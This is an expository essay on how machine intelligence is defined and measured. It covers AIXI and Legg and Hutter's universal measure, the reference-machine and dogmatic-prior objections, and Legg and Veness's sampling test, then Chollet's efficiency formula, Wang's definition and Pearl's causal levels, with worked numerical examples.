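AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2000, achieves the highest possible score. It extends Solomonoff induction from forecasting to acting. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation and reward, it raises the weights of environments that made this outcome likely and lowers the rest. For each possible action, it works out how each environment would respond, what AIXI would do next, and so on into the future. It averages the total rewards using the current weights and takes the action with the highest average.

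Suppose AIXI faces two levers and only two environments remain plausible. The left lever gives 5 points a pull in both. The right lever gives 10 points a pull in the rich environment and nothing in the poor one, and AIXI assigns the rich environment a probability of 20 per cent. If it has one pull, it should choose the left lever, because the right lever's expected reward is only 2 points. If it has ten pulls, it should try the right lever once and then keep to whichever lever is better. This plan's expected total is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56 points, compared with 50 for pulling the left lever every time. But if AIXI assigned the rich environment a probability of 5 per cent, trying the right lever first would lower its expected total to 47.75 points, so it would pull the left lever ten times and never find out what the right one gives.

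AIXI scores highest on Υ almost by definition, because it maximises its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), and Υ measures exactly this weighted total. The idea is still influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its fourteen authors, places AI systems on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI". It describes this endpoint as well understood in theory.

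### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of 2, 5 and 10 bits, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever game | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Card game | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Their scores are

Υ(A) = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.03125 + 0.2 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.231

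Υ(B) = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.03125 + 0.9 × 0.00098 ≈ 0.154

A scores higher, although B does better in two of the three environments. The lever game has eight times the weight of the maze, and the card game adds less than 0.001 to either score.

Now suppose we switch to a reference machine with a built-in command for drawing mazes. The maze now takes 2 bits and the lever game 5. A's score falls to about 0.078 and B's rises to about 0.242, so B now ranks as more intelligent, though neither agent has changed. The actual measure sums over infinitely many environments, and any realistic environment needs a much longer program, but its ranking can also depend on the machine.

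Specialists in algorithmic information theory, the study of program lengths, seldom worry about the choice of machine because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, the theorems they prove hold for every universal machine. Changing the machine adds at most the length of a translator to Kolmogorov complexity. But in Legg and Hutter's formula complexity is an exponent, so adding a constant to it multiplies an environment's weight. A 100-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

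Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that switching to a different reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that both machines were simple.

### Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI behave absurdly. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. Some reference machines give this environment nearly all the weight. An AIXI built on such a machine will follow the rule, because it expects to lose all future reward if it does anything else.

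AIXI will not discover its mistake, because the threatening environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent disobeys. Leike and Hutter call this weighting a dogmatic prior. If the threat starts with 100 times the weight of everything else, AIXI will disobey only when its expected reward from obeying is below about 1 per cent of the maximum. The lever example showed a mild version of the same problem, in which a low prior probability made a useful experiment seem not worth trying.

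The choice of reference machine can rig the scale itself in a similar way. Suppose the worked example has a fourth environment, which gives the full reward of 1 to any agent whose first action is "right" and 0 to any agent that starts with "left". If the reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the weight, every agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99 and every agent that starts with "left" scores at most 0.01, so performance in the maze and the card game hardly matters. AIXI scores near the bottom if its first action is "left". Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable agent, however poor, we can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

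This weakens several claims that AIXI is optimal. AIXI has the highest score only if the examiner uses the machine on which it was built. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent has this property, because for each agent there is some environment that rewards its behaviour and punishes departures from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would always approach the best possible performance in the long run, but a bad prior can prevent this.

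Solomonoff's predictor is less vulnerable than AIXI to a bad choice of machine. Such a choice adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the predictor receives the next digit whatever it forecast, whereas an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

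### Natural machines and more exploration

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of the "natural" reference machine that some people propose using instead of these contrived ones. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes that a suitable class of machines must not be able to assign arbitrary weights to hypotheses, which narrows the choice but doesn't pick out a single machine.

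We could also require any acceptable machine and some standard machine to have short translators for each other. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard. The requirement also may not exclude dogmatic machines. By their figures, a dogmatic machine with a 1 per cent threshold needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the behaviour the dogma enforces, which is very low if the dogma is "do nothing".

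Researchers have also responded by designing agents that explore more than AIXI, which gets stuck because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. One of them, BayesExp, approaches optimal performance on average over time in every computable environment, whichever machine its designer chose. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that another agent, AIQI, which predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the whole environment, can eventually come within any chosen margin of optimal performance.

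Exploration can also be harmful. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet BayesExp's standard of optimality by falling into a trap, a state in which nothing it does makes any difference, because every policy is then optimal. For example, an agent that drank every bottle in a laboratory to learn what was in it could fatally poison itself and still count as optimal.

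These replies improve the agent more than the measure. The score of an agent that explores better still depends on the examiner's choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter's proofs show that some reference machines give absurd rankings. They do not show that two ordinary programming languages would give very different results for real agents, though this can be tested.

### Legg and Veness's test

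Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute every K(μ) and the sum is infinite. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimate it by sampling. They generate random programs, let an agent interact with each one, and average the rewards. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and the researchers don't have to calculate the weights. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

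Legg and Veness's reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Almost any string of these symbols is a working program, which makes it easy to sample programs at random. Because some programs never finish, they discard any that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. They also run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

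They compared a random agent with five learners. The simplest, called Freq, keeps the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The most elaborate was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI that builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for tests of MC-AIXI, which was too slow to run on that many.

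When the agents had 100,000 rounds in each environment, they ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by Freq, the three Q-learners and then MC-AIXI, which scored highest. With fewer rounds, all the learners scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn. Allowing MC-AIXI to simulate more possible futures consistently raised its score. Letting it use a longer stretch of past experience seemed to help only up to a point.

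These results are sensible, but they are only weak evidence that the choice of machine does not matter. Legg and Veness varied details of the BF machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, and each version ranked the agents in much the same order. They did not try a different language, and they say that more machines are needed. They also judged the test by whether it ranked the agents as they expected, which would not reveal a fault that the test shared with their expectations. They did not compare the agents with people, but they mention a related test, with small artificial environments, in which humans did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited the algorithm.

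They explain that a reference machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists, while one like Prolog, built around logical rules, would favour agents that are good at logic. They suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that common real problems have short programs, but such a machine would be hard to build. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a newer possibility, using a language model as the reference machine, set to always give the same output for the same input. That might bring the weights closer to human concerns, but it would make the measure much less independent of human culture.

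### The objection to Occam's razor

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, there would still need to be a reason for simple environments to count for more. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody has given a serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They find the word "simplicity" vague and note that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature and society. Machine-learning researchers have better arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, based on ease of computation and reliable generalisation, and these do not assume that the truth is simple.

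Using Kolmogorov complexity removes the vagueness once we have fixed a machine. The objection that the weights are arbitrary is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter can argue that any set of weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero along an infinite list of environments, so very complex environments must eventually count for little. But this does not require the weight to halve with every bit, nor does it determine the order of the first few environments, which decided the result in the worked example.

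The economists Dominitz and Manski identify the formula as an instance of Bayesian decision theory, in which a decision-maker gives each possible state of the world a probability and maximises the average result. Decision theorists also have methods that need no probabilities. Maximin chooses the option whose worst result is best. In the worked example, A's worst reward is 0.2 and B's is 0.5, so B wins on either machine. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available in each environment, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. A's largest shortfall is 0.7 and B's is 0.4, so B wins again.

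These methods do not depend on the reference machine, but they cannot distinguish between agents when we apply them to all computable environments. One environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent has the same worst result. Other environments give the full reward only to an agent that begins with a particular long sequence of actions. For every agent there is such a sequence that it is very unlikely to produce, so every agent also has the maximum possible worst-case regret. To distinguish between agents, we have to weight the environments or leave some out.

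Dominitz and Manski would leave out some possibilities. They think a large part of intelligence is making a realistic list of the states the world might be in. The list should not be so short that it assumes what nobody knows, or so long that it ignores good evidence. They admit that "realistic" is hard to define. Michael Timothy Bennett, who uses a measure called weakness instead of program length, rejects the preference for short hypotheses on other grounds.

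### What raises an agent's score

The formula directly counts only reward. Prediction, memory, planning and curiosity raise an agent's score only where they bring in more reward. In a complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward, an agent that predicts everything scores the same as one that predicts nothing. Good reasoning earns more reward on average over many environments, but luck can beat it in a particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. A player who says "yes" gets the note, but one who says "yes" to the thirteenth is shot. Anyone intelligent would have learned to say "yes" by then, while someone who had failed to see the pattern might survive.

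*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. A best policy exists only if this function is continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. But agents with different utility functions would no longer share a common scale.

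The formula also favours fast learning indirectly, by an amount that varies with the environment. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards an agent for changing its action every round, but halves the available reward each round. An agent that takes ten rounds to discover this loses more than 99 per cent of the total reward. In an environment that gives rewards only after a million rounds, an agent with the same delay may lose nothing.

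The measure does not penalize an agent for the amount of computation it uses. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that calculates for a century between moves scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately. Legg and Hutter defend this on the grounds that we do not usually judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity that is important for AI research.

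Legg and Hutter also argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. That is true of tests on real machines, which have to work within those limits. But the formula compares agents as if there were no limits, so an agent that nobody could build scores highest. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a bad prior that stops even AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, from taking any action.

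For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that includes running time. One candidate, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes a million times as long counts as about 20 bits longer. This makes complexity computable, but the running-time term applies only to the environment's program and doesn't limit how much computation the agent uses.

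*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) accounts for the resources an agent uses. It replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks and scores an algorithm together with the hardware that runs it, so researchers can compare a system's score with the power it draws. A finite list also makes the score computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

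The formula also does not distinguish between what an agent learns during the test and what its designers built in or taught it beforehand. A slow learner whose designers gave it extensive knowledge of common environments could therefore outscore a fast learner that started with none. Legg and Veness consider letting agents train on sample environments first, and expect that AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine.

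## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new tasks

In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat some of the best human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways within days to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) cites the program as evidence that skill at a task, however high, does not measure intelligence.

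### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying training data. An engineer can write a chatbot by specifying a reply to every query she can think of. Nobody would call the chatbot intelligent, because it only records the results of the engineer's thinking, as a sheet of paper records a mathematician's proof.

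Data can have the same effect. Imagine a program that stores game situations, each paired with a good action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. But storing more situations would not change its rule for judging similarity, which determines how well it copes with unfamiliar ones. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked much like this. He accepted that later systems might generalise better, but said that winning games with unlimited practice could not show that they did.

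In people, skill is good evidence of learning ability, so we wrongly treat it as evidence of the same ability in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and whatever enabled her to learn chess would help her learn many other things. Deep Blue had the same skill because people programmed it to play chess, and its builders found that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess machine. Some AI researchers complain that critics stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that the critics are right, because the intelligence was in the people who wrote the program. His reply suits chess well, but a critic could use it to dismiss anything a machine achieves. Applying it fairly requires measuring how much the machine was given and how much it worked out.

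### The terms of the formula

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He separates the learner from the program it produces. In training, the learner is given a series of situations, writes a program to respond to them, receives feedback and revises itself. Its final program is then tested on new situations without the learner, and the program's average score on them is its skill. For example, if an algorithm trains neural networks to play games, the algorithm is the learner, and its intelligence is distinct from the skill of a finished network it produces for one game.

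The other three terms are comparisons of program lengths. Let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y free of charge. If y contains most of x, K(x | y) is small. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the task, and L₀ the learner before training. The priors are the share of S that the learner already contains:

P = [K(S) − K(S | L₀)] / K(S)

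Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to P, so a chess learner with a botanical encyclopaedia in its memory is barely penalised for it.

Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the learner does not yet have. If Lₜ is the learner at step t and dₜ is the data it receives there, then

E = Σ [K(S | Lₜ) − K(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / K(S)

Irrelevant data adds nothing to E, and neither does information the learner has already learned. But if the learner fails to learn something, that information counts again the next time it appears.

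Generalisation difficulty depends on how far the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training falls short in the test. Let R be the shortest program that would have scored perfectly in training. Then

GD = K(S | R, L₀) / K(S)

(Chollet's prose describes this as the share of S that R and L₀ explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, which is what the rest of his account requires.)

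Suppose the training data consist of two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if the number is above zero". The test point is −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes extra program length, and that a system which always produces the simplest program consistent with its data will do well only where generalization difficulty (GD) is zero. But the example depends on his choice of test point. If −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

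The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where θ is the skill required on the task and ω is the value that whoever sets the test places on reaching it. C is a possible course of training, Pr(C) is its probability, and the sum includes only courses that bring the learner up to the required skill. A learner that succeeds half the time therefore gets about half the credit. (A second version replaces the required skill with the highest the learner can reach.)

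Built-in knowledge lowers a score both by increasing P and by limiting GD, which cannot exceed 1 − P. A system that starts with a complete solution therefore scores zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the shortest adequate program for a board game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners, Quick and Slow, each start with 200 of these bits. Each of 20 lessons supplies 40 of the remaining 800 bits, with no overlap. The shortest program that gets every lesson right, combined with the learners' starting knowledge, still lacks 500 bits of the 1,000-bit program.

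Quick absorbs each lesson the first time. Slow absorbs only 8 bits of a lesson on each pass, so it has to go through the course five times. Each lesson contains 40 bits that are new to Slow on the first pass, 32 on the second, and then 24, 16 and 8. That makes 120 bits for each of the 20 lessons, or 2,400 in all.

| | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons attended | 20 | 100 |
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.2 |
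| Experience, E | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The last row gives the learners' scores if we set ω · θ to 1 and both always succeed. Both end with the same skill, but Slow attended five times as many lessons as Quick, had three times as much experience in Chollet's sense, and has less than half the score. If Quick reached the required skill in only 30 per cent of its attempts, its score would fall to 0.15, below Slow's.

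Now suppose the designers of a third learner build in 600 bits of the solution. It learns as efficiently as Quick and, because of this head start, needs only half as many lessons. Its priors and experience still add up to 1, but its generalisation difficulty can be at most 0.4, so it scores lower than Quick.

### Wang's definition

The formula counts information but not time, so Quick could calculate for a year after every lesson and still score 0.5. Chollet says a definition might also account for the time, computing power and energy a system uses and the risks it takes, but he focuses on information because he thinks it is the most useful guide for research.

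Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system must manage its limited memory and speed. It must also handle new tasks that can arrive at any moment, each with a deadline or at least some urgency. Finally, it must accept tasks of any content, including ones it has no method for and facts that contradict what it believes.

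A program that sorts lists meets none of Wang's requirements for intelligence, because it has a complete procedure and enough time to carry it out. He says it has no intelligence at all, however well it sorts. He considers the opposite of intelligence to be a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. Wang accepts that instinct is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and that neither instinct nor intelligence is any use in a completely unpredictable one. His definition excludes Hutter's AIXI because AIXI never runs short of computing power.

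"Adapt" here refers to the attempt rather than the result. Suppose a farmer plants early after ten warm springs and loses her crop to a late frost. On this definition she has still adapted, because her decision made good use of her experience. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) agrees with Chollet that an intelligent agent must deal with situations nobody foresaw, but prefers this sense of "adapt".

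Wang's system, NARS, shows how the definition can guide a design. It solves each problem by combining general rules of inference, using whatever beliefs and time it has at that moment, rather than following a stored procedure for that type of problem. If someone asks it the same question twice, it may reason differently and reach another answer.

Chollet's formula needs a list of tasks, a required skill level for each and a value for reaching it. Wang's definition needs none of these. He argues against defining intelligence by the problems a system solves, because all software would be intelligent if every problem counted, and AI could never succeed if the only problems that counted were those machines cannot yet solve. Without task scores, however, his definition cannot rank two systems that both adapt. It describes the conditions under which a system must work but supplies no scale, although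 Wang says that intelligence is a matter of degree and that a definition should help to determine the degree.

The definition is popular among specialists. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56 per cent of respondents endorsed it, more than any of the eight alternatives. Chen finds it too broad, because bacteria adapt, some viruses infect several species and tardigrades survive freezing. Most of these examples are not adaptation in Wang's sense, which covers only changes that a single system makes during its lifetime in response to its own experience. The tardigrade's hardiness, for instance, evolved over generations. Chen also says that defining intelligence as adaptation neglects planning for the future, but Wang's account of adaptation includes using past experience to predict what will happen.

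### Adaptability without generality

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (February 2026) also emphasize learning, but they argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI researchers should stop aiming for AGI. They propose aiming instead for a system that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, because the number of possible skills is unlimited and testing each one would never end.

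Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can easily run a program that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. They argue that we think of ourselves as general because we cannot perceive the problems that are beyond us.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to this line of argument, with Musk's support. He says it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing a brain without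 those limits. If "general" requires mastery of most computable tasks, no system that anyone could build will be general.

Chollet takes a position between the two. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, and human bodies can do many things they did not evolve for, such as climbing Everest, but they cannot live on Venus or even in most of the Earth's oceans. Human thinking is similarly broad but limited. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule. Chollet infers that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and he chooses tasks that matter to people. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents.

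Goldfeder and colleagues call their definition most similar to Chollet's, but consider it a contradiction to call an intelligence "general" in a limited sense. They also object to using human performance as the standard, because a system that learns by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them. Their range of tasks is vaguer than Chollet's because it covers tasks outside the human range that have "utility", a word they leave for others to define.

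Speed of learning also differs from Chollet's efficiency. OpenAI Five could play many games at once, so its 45,000 years of practice took far less clock time. A company can shorten that time further by buying more processors, without improving the learning method. Developers can therefore buy speed, measured in clock time, as they can buy skill. Goldfeder and colleagues do mention learning "under realistic resource constraints", and a fair test of speed would have to fix those constraints in advance.

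### Measuring priors and experience

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because every term except skill and its value contains a Kolmogorov complexity. These terms also depend on the choice of reference machine, an objection Bennett (2025) raises against both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*. He argues that a program's performance depends on its hardware and environment, so no measure of the program alone can be objective. He instead builds on Wang's definition, and counts a system as more adaptable if it needs less energy as well as fewer examples.

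The choice of machine is probably less of a problem here than in Legg and Hutter's formula, because Chollet uses program lengths in ratios, not as exponents. A 100-bit translator would change the length of a 1,000-bit solution by at most a tenth, but it could completely change the ratios for a task with a 50-bit solution.

Chollet suggests that researchers use a computable approximation, as he does not expect anyone to calculate the exact value. He offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. To compare two systems in practice, he would give them the same tasks, set a level of skill that both can reach, make sure their priors are similar, and see which needs less experience to reach that level. He designed his ARC puzzles with this kind of comparison in mind, and they give every solver the same few examples.

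This procedure is workable, but it counts examples instead of bits of relevant information. A simple count treats a noisy example the same as a good one, whereas the formula would not count the noisy one against the learner at all. As a result, a learner with poor teaching materials will look less intelligent than it is.

Priors are harder to estimate than experience. The formula counts both in bits of the solution and gives a bit from evolution the same weight as a bit from practice. But Chollet admits that fully measuring a system's priors would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For comparisons with people, he relies on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with some basic knowledge of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Psychologists have not settled the exact list.

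A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a prior. Chollet wants to correct for knowledge about the world but not for built-in learning strategies, because he says those strategies are the intelligence he wants to measure. He concedes that the boundary is unclear. The brain's machinery for navigation, for example, could count as either. His formula doesn't separate the two, because L₀ is the whole initial system, including its learning method, and P includes anything in L₀ that shortens the description of the solution. A learner could therefore score lower for having the assumptions that make it learn well.

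Language models make the problem worse. When a model trained on a large part of the internet is given a new puzzle, its training counts as part of its initial state, and nobody knows how much of the puzzle's solution that state already contains. An adult human brings decades of experience to the same puzzle. The formula can describe a comparison between the two, but we can't yet make that comparison with any precision.

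### Learning curves

Chen objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. As his example of the two students showed, one person may learn faster at first and another near the end.

The formula adds up the experience a learner needs to reach the required skill, whatever the shape of the learning curve, so it does not assume a constant rate. Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet puts experience in the denominator because unlimited data would hide differences between learners. He requires a fixed level of skill for every comparison, so the two students can rank differently at different levels without contradiction.

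But someone has to choose the level, and Chollet calls that choice subjective. Examiners could reduce the problem by reporting the whole curve or averaging over several levels. If two learners' curves cross, though, a single number can't show that each learner does better at some levels.

Chen adds that "learning" means different things for people and machines, since people learn continuously from their surroundings while most AI systems learn only during training. Chollet's framework can cover both because it describes any learner that receives data and changes its state, and he says it could be extended to learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next. But an examiner who tests a person and a machine on the same task must still decide how much and what kind of teaching each should get.

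### The beginner and the expert

If intelligence is efficiency in learning, a bright student who has never held a scalpel may be more intelligent than a surgeon with thirty years' experience whose learning has slowed. Chollet would accept this because he distinguishes intelligence from skill. A patient should still choose the surgeon, but a hospital that wants someone to master an operation nobody has performed before might do better with the student. In Chollet's formula, a task counts towards a learner's intelligence only if the learner reaches the required skill after training.

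The reply is consistent, but it departs from ordinary usage, in which an expert's knowledge is part of her intelligence. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a response to Wang, raises a similar concern about his definition. It suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we speak of animals and human experts.

This objection applies more to Wang than to Chollet. Wang counts attempts to adapt whether or not they succeed, so a system that keeps adjusting sensibly and keeps failing still qualifies as intelligent. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he instead describes intelligence as a system's ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition requires success, but someone then has to decide how much is enough, which means relying again on the task scores he had hoped to avoid.

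## Intelligence as efficiency in finding causes

Chollet's measure rewards a learner for reaching the required skill with little experience, whether or not it has learned why its answers are right. A related view counts a system as more intelligent the fewer observations, trials and other resources it needs to identify what caused its observations. By this standard, the tide program is more intelligent than the tide table because it has found that the moon and sun drive the tides. A second program that found this from half as many readings would be more intelligent still.

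No single text states the whole of this view, but several writers defend parts of it. Bennett would call a system an AGI if it adapted at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" would plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. Bennett requires it to learn causes, but he does not use that ability as his scale. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the other's tasks and some more.

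In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Pearl (2018) expects machines to learn much faster once they have tools for causal reasoning, though he presents this as a postulate. He points out that eagles took millions of years to evolve their eyesight, while people developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand. He attributes the difference to a mental model of the world that people can alter in imagination, asking "What if I do this?" before they do it. Pearl worked out much of the mathematics of causation, which shows what questions a causal model can answer but does not address how quickly anyone can learn one.

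The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues describe children as small scientists who form theories about what causes what and test them in play.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that science aims at explanation, and that prediction is only a way of testing explanations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode on take-off, but not why, or how to prevent it. With unlimited questions, they could find a safe design by trial and error, so an explanation saves them trials. Deutsch does not count trials or observations, however. He thinks people create knowledge by guessing and criticising their guesses, and he judges an explanation by how hard it is to change while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The Greek myth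 that winter comes when Persephone returns to the underworld would work as well with another goddess and another journey. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is harder to change, because it also has to account for summer in Australia during the European winter.

Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, is a working example of a machine that looks for causes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King, whose group built Adam, contrasts it with AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. People chose AlphaFold's problem, training data and measure of success, and King concludes that "prediction alone is not scientific autonomy".

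### Seeing a low reading and causing one

Suppose the air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days. When it is low, a barometer's needle reads low with probability 0.95 and a storm follows with probability 0.8. On other days these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1. The needle therefore reads low on 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 32 per cent of days, and on 89 per cent of those days the pressure really is low. The chance of a storm after a low reading is

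P(storm | needle low) = 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

Now suppose somebody pushes the needle down with a finger every morning. The finger has no effect on the air, so the pressure is low on 30 per cent of these days, as usual:

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A storm comes on 31 per cent of all days, and pushing the needle does not change that probability.

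Both calculations average the chance of a storm over the possible states of the pressure. If x is the reading, y the storm and z the pressure, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first formula uses the probabilities of z given x because someone who sees a low reading learns about the pressure. They would learn nothing about the pressure by forcing the reading, so the second formula uses the ordinary probabilities of z.

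A forecaster who is wrong about causes can still predict well. Suppose she has records of a barometer's needle and of storms, but not of air pressure, and believes that the needle causes the storms. She finds that a storm follows 72 per cent of low readings and 12 per cent of high ones. A colleague who knows about air pressure and sees the same needle makes the same forecasts and has the same log loss. But the forecaster also wrongly believes that holding the needle up would cut the share of stormy days from 31 per cent to 12 per cent.

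About two weeks of pushing the needle down would probably show which of them is right, while a thousand more days of records would not. On each of those days she gives a storm a probability of 0.72 and her colleague gives it 0.31. If he is right, each day's weather adds about half a bit of evidence in his favour on average, so the odds reach 100 to 1 after about 13 days. Recording the pressure as well would show that the needle doesn't improve storm predictions once we know the pressure, but it would not rule out a model in which the needle sets the pressure and the pressure causes the storm.

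### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which he calls association, intervention and counterfactuals. They correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining.

Questions about seeing have the form P(y | x). For example, a shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Questions about doing have the form P(y | do(x)), such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its prices. The shop cannot answer this from its records alone, because its reasons for raising prices in the past may also have affected sales. Questions about imagining have the form P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead. One such question is what Joe would earn now if he had finished college, given his actual salary and his two years there.

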